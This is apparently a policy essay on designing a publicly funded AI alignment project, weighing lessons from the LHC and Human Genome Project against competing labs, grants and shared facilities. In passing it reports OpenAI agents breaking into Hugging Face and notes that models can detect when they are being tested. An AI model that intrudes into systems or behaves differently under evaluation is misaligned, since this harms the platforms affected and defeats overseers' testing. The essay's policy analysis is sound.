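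A measurable target doesn't guarantee success either. The American collider had a precise energy target, and Japan's Fifth Generation engineers could measure the speed of their machines, but neither project succeeded. This feature would transfer only in part, because an alignment project could set targets for pieces of the work, such as catching planted sabotage, but not for the whole problem. Even the genome project's target covered only a step towards the cures that many of its supporters wanted.

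### Shared infrastructure with independent users

This is the most promising feature to copy. A central laboratory could run the processors and arrange access to models, while researchers elsewhere chose their own questions. For important results, two institutions with separate funding could test the same method using different techniques. If both reported to the laboratory's director, they would face the same pressure to agree as two teams inside one physics collaboration.

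The American collider was also going to have two large experiments, and it was still cancelled. A second experiment is useful for catching errors, and alignment researchers may need that more than physicists do, because models can detect when they are being tested. Two teams would still miss some errors. For example, if a company gave both teams a version of its model that differed from the one it sold, both could reach the same wrong conclusion.

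Sponsors tend to postpone the second team when money is short. Plans for the American Electron-Ion Collider put off a second detector, and physicists made the case for one again in *A Second EIC Detector* (2026). The founders of an alignment laboratory should therefore set aside money for independent checks at the start.

### Repeatable modules

The genome project fits Flyvbjerg's case for modular projects well. Its laboratories repeated the same steps millions of times, and each stretch of DNA they sequenced was useful before the rest was complete.

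The LHC shows that building many copies of the same part is not enough to prevent extra costs and delays. The machine has 1,232 main bending magnets, yet magnets accounted for nearly two fifths of the extra cost that CERN revealed in 2001. The magnets also have to work together, and in September 2008, nine days after the LHC started, a faulty connection between two of them damaged the machine. It produced no collisions until November 2009.

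An alignment project could build its data centre in sections and run thousands of evaluations in a standard format, so that a fault in one section or evaluation does not stop the others. This modularity does not transfer to developing new ideas or to a safety case, where one false premise can undermine the whole argument.

### Open data and the limits of security

The genome project benefited from openness at little risk, since no one could use its DNA sequences for cyberattacks. An alignment project would handle more dangerous information. If it released a powerful model's weights, anyone could remove the model's safeguards, and the project could not undo the release.

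Even harmless data can lose their value when researchers publish them. Companies train models on text from the internet, so the next model may be trained on a published test and then recognise it. A laboratory would have to keep some tests secret until it no longer needed them, and let outsiders inspect them under supervision.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects strict security to make recruitment harder and research slower. He says that protecting models from hostile states could require checks on employees' finances and foreign contacts, limits on travel, and windowless rooms without personal devices. He also warns that secrecy makes people less likely to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the American fear during the Cold War that the Soviets led in missiles.

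The project could publish most findings, including failures, and withhold only model weights, current tests and methods of attack. The Bermuda rule about announcing plans in advance would transfer almost entirely. If researchers had to register their important experiments beforehand, they could avoid accidentally duplicating each other's work, and others would notice if an unwelcome result went unpublished.

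### Stage gates: Belfield's pilot

Belfield would use stage gates to build up a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The governments would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current one. The partnership would then train one leading model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. If the pilot succeeded, the governments would buy the following generation of chips, build a larger data centre and train another model. They would decide whether to expand again every one to two years.

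He takes the idea from CERN, which decided separately on each new accelerator and gained experience between them. CERN also considered building the LHC in two phases, but contributions from non-member countries allowed it to go straight to the full design.

A hypothetical example shows how much a sponsor could save. Suppose governments split the 31.5 billion euros for the European laboratory into stages of 1.5, 6 and 24 billion, and expect a one in three chance of passing each of the two gates. Their expected spending, in billions of euros, is

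1.5 + (6 ÷ 3) + (24 ÷ 9) ≈ 6.2.

The governments save money only if the project must pass a test that it could fail. If the reviewers approve everything, the governments spend the full 31.5 billion.

Belfield's pilot has such a test, but most of it doesn't measure progress on alignment. The pilot's main goals are to show that the partnership is feasible and to produce a leading model. It could achieve both without making researchers any better at getting the model to do what people intend. An alignment pilot would have to meet other conditions, such as producing a monitoring tool that catches sabotage devised by an independent team.

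The evidence could also go out of date between gates. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon of AI agents would grow a hundredfold in two years, so a safeguard that worked on the pilot's model might fail on its successor. Refusing to continue would become harder as the partnership grew. Belfield suggests that private projects could eventually join it, and that it could receive the most advanced chips first or even exclusively. A decision to stop would then halt much of the members' most advanced AI development. The most important gates should therefore come early, while governments can still refuse to continue.

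### An outside competitor

Competition seems to have made some scientists work faster. Competition from Celera pushed the public genome project to bring its schedule forward. At the Tevatron, physicists expected the CDF experiment to be first to measure how quickly a certain particle turns into its antiparticle, but the rival experiment DØ published limits on the rate first. CDF then produced a more precise figure, which Grannis and Montgomery think the competition probably prompted.

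Rivalry had a worse effect on the American collider. In the debate before a decision in 1990, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky suggested reducing its energy to save hundreds of millions of dollars. Riordan argues that politics helped defeat the idea, because a smaller machine would have led people to ask why the Americans did not simply join the LHC.

Competition helps most when outsiders can check who is right. An alignment project could invite rival teams to break its safeguards and pay them for every flaw they found. If teams instead raced to announce that a model is safe, the competition would reward the team with the weakest tests.

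### One accountable leader

Evans's long tenure at the LHC contrasts with the turnover at the American collider and in the FBI's Trilogy programme, which lost many of its managers. A likely reason long tenure helps is that someone who stays for years understands why earlier decisions were made and has to live with their consequences.

The dispute over Henry Markram's Human Brain Project is a warning against giving a project leader too much power over the goal. Evans, by contrast, worked for physicists who broadly agreed on what the LHC should do. An alignment project should have one person in charge of its data centre, budget and security, but should not let that person decide which theory of alignment to fund.

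### Stable funding over several years

American funding for the genome project rose every year, from 28 million dollars in 1988 to 437 million in 2003. Congress had to approve the money annually, as it did for the collider, so annual budgets do not always ruin a project. The genome project's annual requests were much smaller than the collider's, and it would have left useful results even if the money had stopped. A modest laboratory could hope for similar treatment, but a project that needed a trillion-dollar training run could not.

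Stability can also protect bad management. When CERN revealed its overrun, the British delegate to the Council asked, "How did they get into this without warning us earlier?" Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that outside reviewers then called for detailed spending records and better communication. An alignment laboratory doing secret research would need such controls from the beginning.

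Governments can combine guaranteed funding with stage gates by applying them to different costs. In the European laboratory's budget, staff and running costs come to 7 billion euros. Governments could guarantee that amount, so that researchers had secure jobs, and make the other 24.5 billion for buildings and equipment depend on results.

| Feature | Successful example | Does it transfer to alignment? | Main reason |
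|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Human Genome Project, Apollo | In part | Researchers can measure pieces of the work but have no test for the whole |
| Shared infrastructure with independent users | LHC | Yes | Separate teams can use the same processors and check each other's results |
| Repeatable modules | Human Genome Project | In part | Data centres and evaluations repeat, but new ideas and safety cases do not |
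| Open data | Human Genome Project | In part | Most findings can be public, but weights, current tests and methods of attack cannot |
| Stage gates | CERN's successive accelerators | In part | Gates save money only if the project can fail them, and evidence may go out of date |
| Outside competitor | Celera | In part | Rivals can find flaws, but a race to declare a model safe rewards weak tests |
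| One accountable leader | LHC | In part | One person can run the infrastructure but should not choose the theory |
| Stable funding over several years | CERN, Human Genome Project | Yes, for a modest laboratory | Governments can guarantee jobs while making large purchases depend on results |
| Interim agreement | Intelsat | Yes | A few governments can start quickly and negotiate wider membership later |

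## A central project compared with the alternatives

A central project could copy every useful feature of the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Genome Project and still fail, but the alternatives might be more likely to fail. Suppose a central project costs $10 billion and has a 20 percent chance of producing a reliable alignment method, while $1 billion of grants has a 5 percent chance. Both would probably fail, but the central project adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success for an extra $9 billion, so it is the better choice if such a method is worth more than $60 billion (9 ÷ 0.15).

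A government can choose among four options:

1. One central project: a single body runs most of the research.
2. Competing laboratories: companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do their own alignment work and decide what to publish.
3. Many grants: independent groups, mostly at universities and nonprofits, choose their own questions.
4. A shared facility: one body runs the computers and arranges access to models, and teams with separate funding and managers decide what to study.

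Companies will do some alignment work whatever governments decide, so in practice a government is choosing what to add to it.

### One Western AGI project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the United States and its allies should merge their efforts to build AGI. They compare centralization with competition and consider what a merger would change.

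A single project would have no Western rivals, so it would have less reason to neglect safety to finish first. Hadshar and Davidson think this effect may be small, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation can restrain competing companies. Competition can also make AI safer, because companies may examine their rivals' systems for faults or publish safety research to look more responsible than the others.

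Pooling Western chips in a central project might lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave time to pause later. But China might centralise its own work in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more money to protect them. It would also attract stronger and earlier attacks. Some weak points increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to protect than several small ones.

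Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A small group might use a single AGI project to take permanent control of the United States. The project would work very closely with the US government, and it would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to sell its best systems. Rules could limit what the project was allowed to do, but its leaders might ignore them once they had enough power.

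For this reason they lean against a single project, though they call the question very unclear and say that anyone confident that centralising would be good should be less confident. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent and doubt that a merger would reduce it by much. A reader who puts the risk much higher would care more about any reduction in racing, but would still have to answer that doubt.

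They also think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. One design they suggest is a central body that does only the initial training and safety tests, and lets several companies adapt and sell models slightly behind the best ones.

### What carries over to a project for alignment alone

The argument about power mostly does not apply to a laboratory that studies other people's models. It has no system of its own that it could use to seize a country, unless it drifts from safety research into building more capable AI. It would have some power if governments let it decide which models companies may release.

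The security argument does apply to the laboratory if several companies lend it their newest models. A thief could then steal all the models in one break-in, whereas today the thief would have to break into each company. The laboratory could reduce this risk by letting researchers work on the models remotely, on the companies' own computers.

An alignment laboratory would do little about racing, because the companies would go on competing. It might weaken their motive to publish safety research if the public came to see such research as the government's job. The loss of innovation is a more serious worry, since researchers who depend on one funder are likely to pursue approaches that share an assumption and would all fail if it were wrong.

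### When slowness helps

Hadshar and Davidson list bureaucracy among the things that might cause the United States to lose its lead. Someone more worried about alignment than about China could count it as a benefit, because if it delayed AGI, alignment researchers would have more time to work.

This holds only if the project replaces the companies' own development, as MacAskill's joint AGI project would, and if no outside rival catches up. Even then, the delay would come at the wrong time. Suppose the project starts with a 12-month lead over its nearest rival and loses eight months to arguments about contracts. It would have only four months of lead left when it reached the stage between human-level AI and superintelligence, where Hadshar and Davidson think safety work is especially valuable. A project that moved quickly and then paused deliberately at that stage would have all 12 months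 to use there.

An alignment laboratory would have none of this benefit, because its committees would slow down safety research while companies kept building more powerful models at the same speed as before.

### Objections to a new Manhattan Project

Some critics accept a large public effort, or at least a large public role, but reject the comparison with the atomic bomb. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two technology executives argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke America's rivals. They write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, quoted in Outlook Business). One country could dominate the others if the project succeeded, and everyone might die if its builders lost control of the system. Other governments would have reason to prevent both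 outcomes, most likely through cyberattacks on the project.

The three propose to turn this threat into a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a stable version would need clear rules about escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

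An alignment project should frighten rivals less, but only if they believe it works on alignment alone. Foreign intelligence officers could not easily tell a guarded data centre where scientists study dangerous models from one where engineers build them. Under Hammond's crash programme, the government would do both. The safety laboratory that Ho and colleagues describe would be easier to trust because it would publish its safety findings and admit foreign members over time.

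Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model. Each programme took about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, equivalent to roughly 100 billion dollars today, but Apollo was public and civilian, while the Manhattan Project was secret and military. Chessen and Martell argue that secrecy would make the public lose trust in AI, as the association with bombs did with nuclear power. They also want the government to fund technical approaches that companies neglect.

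The programme has seven aims, including safety and security research, AI education, a national data infrastructure, nuclear power stations and diplomacy with China. It copies Apollo's openness but not its focus on a single aim, whereas an alignment project could copy both.

Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can likewise decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a nuclear launch, a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. A central project would still leave the decision to one person if its director alone could declare a model safe.

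### Limits first, or a halt

Some campaigners for international limits on AI regard a research centre as a distraction, because they think the main obstacle to safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, not a lack of research. They want governments first to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. They also doubt that the right kind of central project is politically feasible. In their view, governments could realistically set up a new laboratory to try to catch up with the companies, but this would do little for safety, and governments are unlikely to merge the leading companies and pause all other development.

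The campaigners have a point about timing, because inspectors could start with precautions that developers already understand. But a red line against systems that would escape human control is useful only if inspectors can identify those systems, and no test for this exists. Enforcement therefore depends on some of the research that the campaigners rank below it.

Governments could avoid this difficulty by limiting computing power, which they can measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt based on such limits. The institute considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and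 monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building.

The agreement would also ban research into better training algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could produce a model that would take 243 times (3⁵) as much computing power today, which would make the limit ineffective.

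They want the halt to last as long as alignment requires, possibly decades. They reject a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for several years and experts agreed that the methods worked. Another possible condition for lifting them is a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A central project could therefore either replace a halt or follow one.

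A long halt would remove the main objection to slow institutions, because a treaty organisation that took eight years to produce results, as CERN did, would have plenty of time. But alignment researchers would have only existing models to study, and could not check whether their methods worked on stronger ones until the halt ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. A government cannot plan its research around a halt, although research it funds now would still be useful if one came.

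### Commercial pressure

Companies have the models, the computers and many of the best researchers, but competition between them weakens the case for leaving alignment to them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a petition in July asking Washington to support an international means of slowing AI development.

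A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies can each release a product at once or wait six months to do extra safety work. If both wait, each earns $8 billion. If only one waits, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $10 billion. If neither waits, each earns $4 billion. A company earns more by releasing at once whether its rival waits ($10 billion instead of $8 billion) or not ($4 billion instead of $2 billion). Both therefore release at once, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had waited.

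The pressure falls mainly on work that delays a release or prevents failures that customers would never notice. OpenAI's Superalignment team did this kind of work and had trouble getting processors. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models, months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

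### Duplicated work and unpublished results

Five companies that work separately may each spend a year discovering that the same method fails. Some repetition is useful, but only if the companies compare results. A company may not want to share a successful method, which may give it an advantage, or a failed one, which may reveal a flaw in a product it already sells. If it drops an unsound method without telling anyone, a competitor may adopt the same method.

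Independent groups that live on grants have more reason to publish, but mainly their successes. Suppose 20 groups test a worthless method, and each has a 5 percent chance of getting a good result by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If one of 20 groups succeeds by luck and publishes, and the other 19 move on, readers will see one success and no failures. Registering experiments in advance would prevent much of this. A shared facility could enforce registration more easily than a funder of separate groups, because its staff would know what each team had run on the facility's computers.

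### The antitrust lawsuit

Companies that try to escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreement may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, arguing that a joint slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

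The plaintiffs still have to prove that the public statements amount to an agreement. But the suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, because any company that joins safety talks now has to consider the legal risk. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said work could begin without one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption, and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

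Lawyers disagree about how large an obstacle antitrust law is. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a bill that would protect legitimate joint work on AI security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have several legal ways to cooperate. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure.

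Antitrust law is probably less of a risk for joint research than for an agreement to slow AI development, because two companies that share a test for deception still compete on price and speed. A public body would reduce the risk further, since each company could lend it models and use its findings without making any agreement with a rival.

### The White House Accord

American companies are already trying a form of coordination that needs no central laboratory. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept outside assessment, and have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance. The accord has no means of enforcement. Duball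 reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

In December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

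If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors three months after signing, while Britain's AI Safety Institute took about a year from proposal to first results. This speed is an advantage of coordinating existing organisations over founding a new one. However, the audits rely on the companies' own standards, so an auditor can check that a company runs the tests it promised to run, but not that a model which passes them is safe. The accord also does not require the companies to share research. It is useful for making them apply what they know, but a central project or shared facility would still be needed for problems that none of them has reason to solve.

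### The four options compared

| Option | Overspending | Lateness | No usable result | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | High if it builds data centres or tries to match the companies, low if it borrows models | High if it needs a treaty or new buildings | Likely if it backs one approach or cannot get recent models | Large: every developer may adopt the same unsound method |
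| Competing laboratories | Little public money at risk | Work starts at once, but releases may not wait for it | Likely on problems that do not affect sales | Varies: errors differ between companies, but may stay hidden |
| Many grants | Low, because each grant has a limit | Quick to start, slow to grow | Likely for work that needs large computers or the newest models | Small, unless a lucky result misleads others |
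| Shared facility | Moderate, and it can buy fewer processors | Moderate, less if it rents computers at first | Likely if companies refuse to lend models | Moderate: separate teams can catch errors, but may share flawed models |

Grants are the safest way to spend money but the least able to produce a complete method, because no group is responsible for fitting the pieces together. A shared facility removes the shortage of computing power but still leaves no one with that responsibility. A central project could take it on, but more would be lost if it failed. If it hired half of the world's few hundred technical safety researchers and then failed, the field would lose whatever they would have found elsewhere, as well as the money.

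The options differ most on false confidence, which is the most serious failure. Suppose five companies each choose an alignment method independently, and each method has a 30 percent chance of being unsound. The chance that all five are unsound is 0.2 percent (0.3⁵), but the chance that at least one is unsound is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). Now suppose a central project does better research and gives all five companies the same method, which has a 20 percent chance of being unsound. The chance that at least one company relies on an unsound method falls from 83 to 20 percent, but the chance that all of them do rises from 0.2 to 20 percent.

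Which is worse depends on how much damage one misaligned system can do. If a single one could cause a global catastrophe, the central project is far safer. If other companies' aligned systems could help people detect and contain it, a variety of systems is worth keeping. In practice, the companies' errors would not be independent, because the methods they favour share most of their weaknesses, so these figures overstate the protection that competition offers.
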